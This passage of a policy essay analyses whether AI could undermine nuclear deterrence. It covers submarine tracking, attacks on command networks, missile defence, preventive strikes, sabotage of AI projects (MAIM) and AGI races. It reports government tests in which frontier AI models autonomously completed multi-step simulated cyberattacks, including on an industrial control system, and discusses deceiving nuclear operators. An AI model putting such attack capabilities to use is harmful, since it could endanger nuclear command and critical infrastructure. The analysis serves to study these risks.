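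Pimpale sets a lower standard of certainty than Winter-Levy and Lalwani do. He thinks a surprise attack would be most feasible in peacetime, when bombers would be on their airfields, mobile launchers in their garrisons and most submarines in port, leaving only a few hidden at sea. If three were at sea and *p* were 0.90, an attacker would have a 73 per cent chance of sinking all three. The defender could undo this advantage by sending more submarines to sea and launchers onto the roads, and it would probably do so at any sign that an attack was being prepared. The attacker could test its sensors beforehand by hunting its own submarines or secretly following the enemy's, which is more testing than Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow for. But it could not test the whole attack or find out what tricks the defender was saving for a war.

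A 27 per cent chance of missing a submarine would deter almost any government. The engineering evidence therefore supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani as long as AI mainly improves the analysis of existing sensors. Their view probably holds somewhat longer for submarines than for mobile missiles. The evidence is much less informative about a world in which one state leads by several years and AI does most of the research. Pimpale has shown that such a lead could create periods when defenders had no time to respond, but he has not shown that an attacker could be confident of destroying everything during one of them. He thinks an attack could succeed even if it missed a submarine or two, provided the attacker also delayed the defender's order to fire and shot down most of the missiles that followed.

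## Engineering assessments: could AI disable command networks or stop the missiles that survive?

An attacker could prevent retaliation without finding every weapon, either by keeping a valid launch order from reaching the surviving crews or by destroying their missiles in flight. Pimpale expects AI to help an attacker lower both the fraction of surviving crews that receive an order (*c* in the formula for retaliation) and the fraction of missiles that get past defences (*p*).

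### From warning sensor to launch order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, follows a warning through the American command network. The Pentagon wants two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radars, to report the same event. It issued this guidance after a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack.

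Officers assess the warning in conferences over secure lines. The president proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses from prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including satellites, radio, and aircraft that trail long wire antennas to reach submerged submarines. No crew member can launch alone. An intercontinental attack may leave as little as 15 minutes for all of this, and an attack from a submarine near the coast may leave even less.

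According to Lalwani, the American command network has more than 150 systems. Many of them use analogue technology that the Pentagon is only now replacing, and which gives hackers little to attack. Hays thinks the risk is growing where old equipment connects to new digital components, because malware or false data could enter there. Digital equipment also has longer supply chains for defenders to check.

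Satellites are another weak point. The United States relies on a few large ones for warning and communications, and General John Hyten, a former head of its nuclear forces, called the warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon wants to spread the work over many smaller satellites, some of them commercial, which would be harder to destroy completely but also harder to certify. Its rigorous certification process for nuclear command systems was designed for closed systems, and Hays reports that the Pentagon is deploying the new networks faster than anyone can settle how to certify them. Some satellites that carry nuclear communications are used mostly for conventional military traffic, an example of the entanglement that SIPRI warns about.

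An attacker could also target the people in the network. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists, one of whom remarked that "you don't have to touch a system to attack it". Data from phones and apps could identify the people who operate nuclear forces, and AI could then send each of them a tailored deception. False information could also make a president doubt the warning of a real attack, or doubt that his forces were ready to respond. Amodei worries about similar influence operations, and both accounts give little detail. Shaw and colleagues collected concerns without trying to reach a consensus or estimate how likely such an operation would be to succeed. The operation would have to mislead a great many crews, each with more than one person checking the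 order. The president is a more promising target, because in the United States he alone can authorise a launch.

### Why an attacker could not count on silence

States protect their command networks mainly by duplicating them. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and AI cannot change that. If the American ground centres failed, officers aboard aircraft could take over under classified procedures and send launch commands to the silos. AI might help an attacker track those aircraft and the command posts that move by road, but the attacker would still have to destroy all of them almost simultaneously.

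Suppose a launch order can travel by five routes, and a cyber attack has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one. If the routes fail independently, the attack has a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that the order gets through. If all five depend on one component, a single flaw could disable them all. Winter-Levy thinks states guard against such shared flaws by using different frequencies and software. Modernisation could undermine that protection if engineers put the same new software on every route.

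Even cutting all communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and which may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy describes as designed to retaliate automatically if an attack had destroyed the national leadership. If Perimeter treats a loss of contact as a sign that the leaders are dead, an attacker that cut Moscow's communications could trigger the launch it was trying to prevent. The United States may be more vulnerable to such an attack, since Hays finds no public evidence that its submarines carry orders like the British ones.

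An attacker also has no good way to test a cyber weapon against a nuclear network. Trying it on the real network might look like the start of a first strike. Practising on a copy is safer, but the copy is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Powerful AI could build a better copy from the same information, but it could not supply facts that nobody had collected. The attacker would also probably need to maintain access to the real network for months or years, during which the defender might discover the intrusion, or replace the vulnerable equipment without knowing about it.

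An attacker could more plausibly aim to delay a response. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack launch-on-warning systems outright but could find flaws that would help confuse or slow them. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree prevents false alarms, but it also means that an attacker could cause hesitation by casting doubt on either one. Pimpale adds that a submarine-launched missile on a low, fast path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. A country delayed by ten minutes might therefore lose its silos. The delay would matter much less for a submarine that the attacker isn't already tracking, because it can wait for days while the government repairs a communications route or finds another.

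### What the British tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the best public evidence on AI and hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed markedly better than earlier ones in simulated attacks with many steps. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the model also solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles. Two years earlier, the best models could barely solve beginner-level ones.

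AISI also uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses that a model must find and exploit in order. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes two. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

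The tests show that AI can carry out a long attack without a person choosing each step. The industrial result is more relevant to nuclear command, since it suggests that specialised machinery isn't safe merely because it differs from an office network. But AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, and getting into a closed military network may be the hardest part of a real attack. AISI acknowledges that the ranges were also small, with no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The missing penalty matters because one alarm in a nuclear network could ruin an attacker's whole war plan.

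Even if nuclear networks were as weak as the corporate range, an attacker would have to block every route a launch order could take. With a 60 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent routes, the attacker would block all five about 8 per cent of the time. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

The rate of improvement is more worrying than the test scores. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded even the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. If progress continues at near this rate, tests against undefended networks will soon be too easy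 to be informative. Tests against active defenders would be much more informative about nuclear command, but they still would not give an attacker confidence about a network that no outsider can examine.

### Interceptors, warheads and decoys

A missile defence has to detect a launch, predict where each warhead is going and hit it before it lands. The warheads travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a single intercontinental missile, but would do much worse against many arriving together. The attacker can also release decoys that look like warheads to radars or heat sensors, and decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors.

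An example with invented numbers shows how much the size of the retaliation matters. Suppose a country has 200 interceptors, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, and its rival has 1,000 warheads. The results are averages.

| What the rival launches | Interceptors fired | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 warheads | One at each of 200 warheads | 860 |
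| 50 warheads left after a first strike | Four at each warhead | Fewer than 1 |
| 50 warheads and 200 identical-looking decoys | One at each of 200 objects | 22 |
| The same, but software rejects nine in ten decoys and, by mistake, one in ten warheads | Three at each of 65 objects | 6 |

Against the full arsenal, the defence stops only 14 per cent of the warheads, too few to protect the cities. Against the 50 that survive a first strike, it stops over 99 per cent and has about a two-in-three chance of stopping every one. So *p* falls as the retaliation gets smaller, whereas the simple formula treats it as fixed. A defence that seems harmless on its own can therefore frighten a rival that fears a first strike.

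Decoys restore much of the threat, and AI can remove some of it. In the last row, five of the six warheads that get through do so because the software mistook them for decoys, so buying more interceptors would not stop those five. The result depends on whether the software has learned what the rival's warheads and decoys look like, and the rival controls most of the evidence. Winter-Levy points out that states can hide their decoys or change how the decoys behave in missile tests, so that observers train AI systems on misleading data. The independence assumption also favors the defense, because one new kind of decoy could fool the software every time.

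AI might help a defence predict a missile's path sooner, combine data from many sensors and speed up the decision to fire. Winter-Levy also suggests advances in materials could produce lighter, more agile interceptors. These improvements would raise the hit rate, but a defence with 200 interceptors still could not hit more than 200 objects unless one interceptor can destroy several.

### Golden Dome and the price of interceptors

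President Trump announced Golden Dome, the current American programme, in May 2025. He promised sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space, with a success rate "very close to 100 percent". Shaw and colleagues call this claim extraordinary and note that the system had not yet demonstrated its capabilities. They also expect Russia, China and North Korea to look for other ways to threaten the United States.

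Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases warheads and decoys. But each interceptor spends most of its time over the wrong part of the world, so the United States would need many in space for each one within reach of a launch. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands, as in Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the government abandoned because of its cost. Launches have become much cheaper without help from powerful AI. According to Shaw and colleagues, a million inflation-adjusted dollars put about 15 kilograms into low orbit on the Space Shuttle in 1981 and about 667 kilograms on a Falcon Heavy in 2018.

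Missile defence as a whole remains expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States could spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He gave that figure in conversation without breaking it down, so it is only a rough guide.

Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the economics of missile defence. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. An interceptor costing $100,000 would strongly favour the defender, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. A threefold fall, closer to what the accounts he cites support, would leave the interceptor costing over $3 million.

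His argument is stronger for a defence that only has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. In the example above, one warhead in 20 survived. If each missile carries one warhead, the rival must build 20 missiles, for $20 million, to have one more left to fire. The four interceptors needed to stop it would cost $40 million at the present price in Pimpale's illustration, but about $13 million after a threefold fall. The attacker would also need weapons to destroy the other 19 missiles. Even so, a modest fall in interceptor costs could matter a great deal here, though it would do little against an intact arsenal. The rival could respond more cheaply by adding decoys to the missiles that survive.

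American policy has also blurred the line between defence and attack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a strongly critical magazine article, traces the phrase "left of launch" to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. The phrase means stopping missiles before they take off, and now covers cyber attacks and sabotage as well as strikes on launchers. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected when a later Pentagon review made attacks on launchers part of missile defence, because she thought this amounted to a first-strike capability. The article says left-of-launch methods disrupted North Korean missile tests under President Obama. Disrupting an occasional test is far easier than preventing a wartime launch, but a rival that saw cyber weapons, strike forces and interceptors all growing would have reason to fear the combination.

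### How a defender can respond, and how quickly

The quickest way to protect a command network is to change the orders. A government can tell its submarine commanders in advance what to do if they lose contact, which takes little more than a letter and requires no AI. But this weakens control. Hays describes two demands on any nuclear command system, that weapons always work when the president orders it and that they never work otherwise. Advance orders help meet the first demand but make the second harder to meet, because a commander might mistake a broken radio for the destruction of the country.

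Repairing software takes longer. A defender with good AI can search its own network using the design plans, while an attacker has to guess at the design. This advantage should grow as AI gets better at finding flaws. A state whose AI is years behind would not have it, and even a leading state may find flaws faster than it can fix them if every change to a nuclear system has to pass formal certification.

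Replacing hardware is a slow and expensive response. The US Air Force has awarded a $13 billion contract to replace its airborne command posts. The Space Force has awarded a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites in a new nuclear communications system, which is due to replace the current one by the 2030s. Hays thinks the systems now going into service may have to operate in an age of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He calls today's designs wholly unprepared for this and urges officials to start planning for it. He doesn't explain how a superintelligent system would defeat them, but a network built to last for decades has to face attackers much more capable than the ones its designers know about.

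A state worried about a rival's missile defence has more time to respond, because a large defence takes years to build and the state can see the interceptors being deployed. It can add relatively cheap decoys, put more warheads on existing missiles or attack the defence's satellites. It can also use weapons that bypass the defence, though a new one takes years to develop. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles under water, and Winter-Levy notes that a state might even smuggle a small nuclear device into enemy territory.

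A country could use new software to improve how its existing interceptors recognise decoys, without building or launching anything, and its rival could not see the change by satellite. The country itself would not know how well the software worked against the rival's real decoys, but the rival might still assume the worst and build more missiles.

Some governments may choose a faster response to both threats by relying more heavily on launch on warning. A missile that has left its silo no longer needs a working command network, and a large salvo can overwhelm a defence that would have stopped the few missiles left after a first strike. Pimpale expects states to move in this direction if they merely believe that AI is weakening their deterrents. Launch on warning costs much less than a new fleet of submarines, but it leaves less time to discover that a warning is false, for example because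 it came from a training tape.

Faster science helps both sides, but it helps the defender more. An attacker has to make cyber weapons, tracking systems and interceptors work together on the first attempt, and has to build and launch much of that equipment beforehand. A defender can often gain time by using decoys or changing its orders. An attack is most likely to succeed against a country with few warheads and much weaker AI. Russia, by contrast, could lose 95% of its deployed warheads and still launch about 90, each with decoys.

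## Strategic theory: the incentive to strike before a rival's AI matures

Deterrence could fail before anyone builds a weapon that threatens it. Suppose a government learns that in three years a rival's AI will probably be able to find its submarines and block its launch orders. If it expects to lose its ability to retaliate, it has a reason to use force now, while its nuclear weapons still discourage the rival from hitting back hard.

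Strategists call this a preventive attack, meaning an attack that a state makes now to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. It requires no hostile intent on either side. The rival may sincerely promise never to abuse its advantage, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was dominant. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. They think it especially plausible where a state cannot credibly bind itself in advance not to use AGI for domination. (They define AGI as AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field, which is close to Amodei's powerful AI.)

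The most likely target is the rival's AI project. Large datacentres cannot move, so a state with no hope of destroying its rival's nuclear forces could still attack the rival's datacentres with hackers, saboteurs or missiles.

Whether to attack depends on a comparison of expected losses. Let *L* be what a state would lose if its rival gained a decisive advantage, *q* the chance of that if the state waits, and *r* the chance of it even after an attack. Let *A* be the cost of attacking, including whatever the victim does in return. Attacking then looks better than waiting when

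*A* < (*q* − *r*) × *L*.

In an example with invented values, domination by a rival would mean a loss of *L* = 100, and attacking would mean a loss of *A* = 20. If an attack would cut the chance of domination from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss from domination by 40, which is more than the 20 lost by attacking, so the state attacks. If the chance was only 5 per cent to begin with, an attack could reduce that expected loss by at most 5, so the state waits.

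*A* is much larger when the victim has nuclear weapons. In the first case above, suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. The attack would then be worthwhile only if the chance of it leading to nuclear war were below 2 per cent. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects datacentres too, but a government might still attack if it was frightened enough or thought its sabotage would go undetected.

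### Gradual and abrupt gains

In OpenAI's paper on AI and international security, Pruet and colleagues use a two-nation scenario to compare two ways AI might advance. One nation leads in AI and can either race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

If AI improves gradually as its developers spend more on it, the weaker nation has little reason to attack. It would lose by attacking, and the harm from waiting is tolerable. If small increases in resources bring sudden jumps in ability, a short lead may quickly become decisive. Waiting could then harm the weaker nation more than attacking would. In the formula, *q* is low in the gradual case and high in the abrupt one. In both cases, AI's benefits outside defence give the leader a commercial reason to keep its lead, which is what its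 rival fears.

Pruet and colleagues give an example of how a jump might happen. Some military situations contain traps, in which a move looks attractive at first but turns out badly several steps later. If a trap closes at the eighth step, an AI planner that looks seven steps ahead will fall into it, while one that looks eight steps ahead will not. A modest improvement in planning could let one side set traps that the other could not avoid. This could plausibly explain a sudden advantage in logistics or manoeuvre, but it applies less well to nuclear forces, because an attacker cannot locate a submarine by planning further ahead.

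They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow fields such as hacking. This may be the hardest case for a nuclear-armed rival to judge, because the rival could not tell from the AI's general ability which part of its own deterrent to repair. For example, AI that was exceptional at finding software flaws but mediocre at engineering might threaten a command network while leaving submarines as safe as before.

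The weaker nation's beliefs matter more than which case it is actually in. Pruet and colleagues argue that a nation is less likely to strike first if it believes it will have time to respond to a disruption. But they point out that AI could make discoveries inside a datacentre that outsiders have almost no way to see, so a government might not know whether an abrupt gain had happened.

The scenario may overstate the danger by assuming that one nation is permanently behind. A government that is seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates China is, can hope to catch up, which gives it a reason to wait. But a narrow gap may also tempt the leader to attack, because it stands to lose its advantage.

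### What a first strike has to be worth

The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts a number on the restraint that nuclear retaliation provides. His main subject is the race to AGI, which he compares with a nuclear standoff between two states. The nuclear comparison uses four quantities:

- *V* is the value of the prize. Elsewhere in the paper it is the economic value of AGI. Tan does not redefine it for the nuclear case, where the natural reading is the value to the attacker of having disarmed its enemy.
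- *I* is the cost of acting, which the attacker pays whether or not it succeeds.
- *D* is the cost of catastrophe, in this case the enemy's nuclear retaliation.
- π is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. (It has nothing to do with circles.)

An attacker gains *V* with probability π, suffers *D* with probability 1 − π, and pays *I* either way. Tan sets the payoff of waiting at about zero, because a state that waits survives and keeps what it has. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when

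π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0.

Solving for *V* gives the threshold, the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and the probability of success π is 0.5, then *V*\* = (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102. If π rises to 0.99, *V*\* falls to (1 + 1)/0.99, or about 2.

| Chance that a first strike succeeds (π) | *V*\* if *D* = 100 | *V*\* if *D* = 1,000 |
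|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 910 | 9,010 |
| 0.50 | 102 | 1,002 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 112 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 11 |

If nuclear war were ten times as terrible, the threshold would rise by 900 at even odds, but by only about 9 when a strike is 99 per cent likely to succeed. The horror of nuclear war therefore deters an attacker much less when the attacker is confident of escaping retaliation.

Against the fleet of ten submarines discussed earlier, an attacker that destroys each one with 90 per cent probability has a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all, which gives a threshold of about 190 when *D* is 100. If better tracking raised the probability for each submarine to 99 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 12.

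Tan assumes that leaders are risk-neutral, meaning they would treat a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 cities as equivalent to the certain loss of one. Real leaders are probably more cautious. They also have to guess π, and a leader who estimated π at 0.99 based on an untested plan might well be wrong.

For preventive attack, the more serious problem is the zero that Tan assigns to waiting. A state that expects to lose its deterrent does not keep what it has by waiting. If it expects to lose *W*, the threshold becomes

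*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D* − *W*) / π.

At even odds and with *D* = 100, a state that expected to lose 51 or more by waiting would strike for purely preventive reasons, even if it gained nothing from winning. But a state falling behind in AI is unlikely to have even odds of disarming its rival. If π is close to zero, it would launch a nuclear first strike only if it thought waiting was worse than nuclear war. It is therefore more likely to turn to sabotage, while the danger of a disarming strike comes mainly from the state that is ahead.

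### Why a race to AGI may lack this brake

For the AGI race, Tan gives π a different meaning. It becomes the probability that the first AGI is aligned, so that it does what its makers intend. If it is not, he assumes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*, whichever of them caused it. He also introduces *S*, the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second. The leader and the follower then expect

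Leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Both expressions contain the same term for catastrophe, so it cancels when a state subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead or follow. The threshold for deploying first becomes *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not depend on *D*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the second state gets nothing (*S* = 0), alignment has a 50% chance of success, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100. A state would race to deploy any AGI worth more than 2, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 102. If the AGI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower expects to lose 50. Each state therefore prefers to lead, but both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

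A state has more reason to go first if it believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI is ten percentage points more likely to be aligned, it gains an extra 10 from going first when *D* is 100. This gain grows the more the state fears catastrophe. Tan counts Amodei among the company leaders who reason this way.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the first state's decision only if the rival is certain to deploy when that state holds back. Tan accepts this condition because he models a race that is already under way. He contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fear of catastrophe might therefore prevent a race even if it could not stop one that had begun.

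His other main assumption is that the first state to reach AGI dominates completely, but relaxing it changes the result less than one might expect. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, the threshold in the example would rise only from 2 to 4. The follower's share would have to reach about 49.5 per cent before the leader would wait for a prize large enough to justify the risk to both states together. The same reckless race could therefore occur even if the winner gained only a fairly ordinary advantage.

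The assumption matters a great deal to Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence. He says that an AGI race has no credible second strike, because the winner would dominate its rival in every domain, including militarily. This takes for granted that AGI would let a state disarm a nuclear power, which the engineering evidence leaves in doubt. If the follower's submarines survived, it could threaten the leader with a punishment that would not cancel out, because it would fall on the leader alone. An expected punishment of 20 would raise the threshold in the example from 2 to 42.

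Other arguments also cast doubt on complete domination. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical power. The state would have to use AGI to do valuable tasks more cheaply than it could by other means, which might sometimes be unworkable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AGI did not give the winner a decisive advantage, other nations could resist the winner together and might catch up. These arguments weaken the case for a preventive attack only if the government considering one accepts them.

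### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A threat to answer a rival's AGI with nuclear war would be hard to believe. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, describe a smaller threat of sabotage. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the leading AI powers' position because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

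Sabotage under MAIM is mainly meant to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened. A state that relies on sabotage therefore has to detect the dangerous project while there is still time to stop it. A nuclear power doesn't need such early warning if it is prepared to wait for explosions on its territory before retaliating.

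The proposal also depends on distinguishing a "destabilising" project from ordinary AI work. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He expects such research to take months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. The paper's appendix names further dangerous capabilities, including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to use inspections as well as spying, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give each state the leverage to demand inspections.

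An escalation ladder is meant to keep the conflict limited. A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks if that failed, and then to physical attacks on datacentres. The final step would be broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down, and the attacker can see whether each step was enough before taking the next.

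Both sides would need to agree on where each step begins. A datacentre that trains a frontier model may also process intelligence for the armed forces, and its power station may also supply a missile base. The country attacked might mistake a limited strike on an AI project for the start of a war. The entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces creates the same risk.

### Can sabotage deter?

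The most detailed critique comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of advanced AI. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that the proposal has difficulty meeting most of them.

The red line is the weakest point. MIRI argues that by the time AI is doing all of its own research, there may be too little time left to respond. Progress towards that point is also gradual, so a state can always take one more small step without clearly crossing the line. For example, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose steeply during 2026, but there was no clear percentage at which a Chinese official should have become alarmed. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can often improve a model after training. A foreign government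 relying on espionage would know even less.

Inspections might help, but MIRI sees a circular problem. A state would gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage if its rival crossed a line, but it could not tell whether the rival had crossed that line without inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Better observation would also create a danger, because in Tan's model a state that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush to deploy its own unsafe AGI, since it gains nothing by coming second.

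MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. The Stuxnet worm, which destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites and owners, so an attacker would struggle to reach them all. The MIRI author also took part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. In his experience both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though he admits that a handful of games is weak evidence.

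In the earlier formula, *r* stays close to *q* if an attack only delays the rival's AI. An attack that cuts the chance of domination from 60 per cent to 50 reduces the expected loss by 10, which does not justify the loss of 20 from the attack itself. MIRI concludes that a state would have to threaten something worse than sabotage to deter a rival that believed world dominance was at stake. That would be deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of general war.

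The objection is sound, but delay can be more valuable than MIRI allows if the defender uses the time to restore its deterrent. Pimpale expects a state to need only months to protect mobile missiles but years to replace submarines. A year's delay might therefore give China time to protect its mobile launchers, but it would do little for Britain's submarine fleet.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacentres. Rivals can see factories and datacentres far more easily than they can judge what a model can do. Drawing the line there would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much willingness to accept that delay. MIRI also asked in 2025 why, if states were already inclined to sabotage dangerous projects, nobody could yet observe threats or attacks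 beyond export controls. Successful covert sabotage would leave little public evidence, but a threat can deter only a target that knows about it, so the lack of visible threats counts against the claim that MAIM already exists.

Others share these doubts, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, maintaining that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn that impulse into a system of deterrence. If this is right, rejecting MAIM would leave the world with sabotage and no agreed limits on it. This is a good answer to the objection that sabotage is dangerous, but it doesn't solve the problem that a state cannot deter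 hidden projects it doesn't expect to detect.

MAIM works only if each side's AI remains vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to do nearly the opposite by making AI systems and the industries around them resilient enough to survive an attack. They draw on the Cold War, when developments in nuclear strategy steadied the rivalry between the superpowers. A submarine at sea gives an enemy little reason to strike first, and AI that could survive sabotage might do the same.

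Resilience would remove the benefit of a small attack, but a state that expected its rival to dominate it would still be afraid. If it could no longer stop the rival's AI with a computer virus, it might give up, or it might consider a larger attack. Resilience therefore works best if the weaker state also has a secure nuclear deterrent and knows it. That state could then tolerate a rival's lead in AI, because the lead would not leave it defenceless.

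### Planning for a Chinese breakthrough

Most of this theory concerns a weaker state attacking a stronger one, but the United States might also consider a preventive attack. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, Stokes recommends that American officials run a scenario exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants them to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

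The CNAS study assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when or whether it will arrive, and calls its method "informed speculation". It divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. The incentive for a preventive attack should be strongest in the second phase, when the state that is behind can still hope to stop its rival. But the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, and an official planning to act "just before" China succeeds would then not know when to do so.

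Stokes recommends both an exercise to examine an attack on China's AGI efforts and diplomacy with Beijing. The danger that would justify attacking a nuclear-armed China is smaller if AGI does not automatically bring dominance. Stokes also doubts that China is wholly committed to developing AGI. He finds that it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. The exercise might be useful because it could persuade officials that an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war. He also proposes better tracking of the resources that AGI requires, and diplomatic channels with China in which AGI is on the agenda.

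Thinking through the use of force can alarm the target country. If Chinese officials concluded that the United States was preparing to stop their AI programme, they would have reason to hide it, disperse it and speed it up. Doing so would make the programme harder to monitor and leave American officials less time to decide. If the US government ran an exercise on using force to stop a rival's AGI programme, it would count as rehearsal, the fourth level on the scale of seriousness. A think tank's call for such an exercise shows only what an outside specialist thinks the government should do.

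### How racing could raise the nuclear risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. To show why racing tempts governments, they model the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

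| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

They think this picture leaves out many of the downsides of racing, including greater nuclear instability. If a state believes that AGI lets its owner dominate others, a rival's rush to build AGI is a reason for war. A racing state also gives up some caution for speed, which leaves other states less time to adapt.

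The risk of a preventive attack can make restraint the better choice. Suppose that a state racing alone has a 20 per cent chance of provoking an attack that reduces its payoff by 10. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so it does better by holding back as long as the other side does too. (Only the order of the payoffs matters in the original game, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength.) Once both states are racing, this risk gives neither a reason to stop, because a state that stopped alone would still fall from 2 to 0. And if the threat fails to deter a state from racing alone, that state faces the 20 per cent chance of an attack.

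Frelinger and Mueller also attribute part of the danger to what governments expect. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, poses serious risks to the United States. Two governments could fight over AGI even if they were wrong to expect it to bring total victory.

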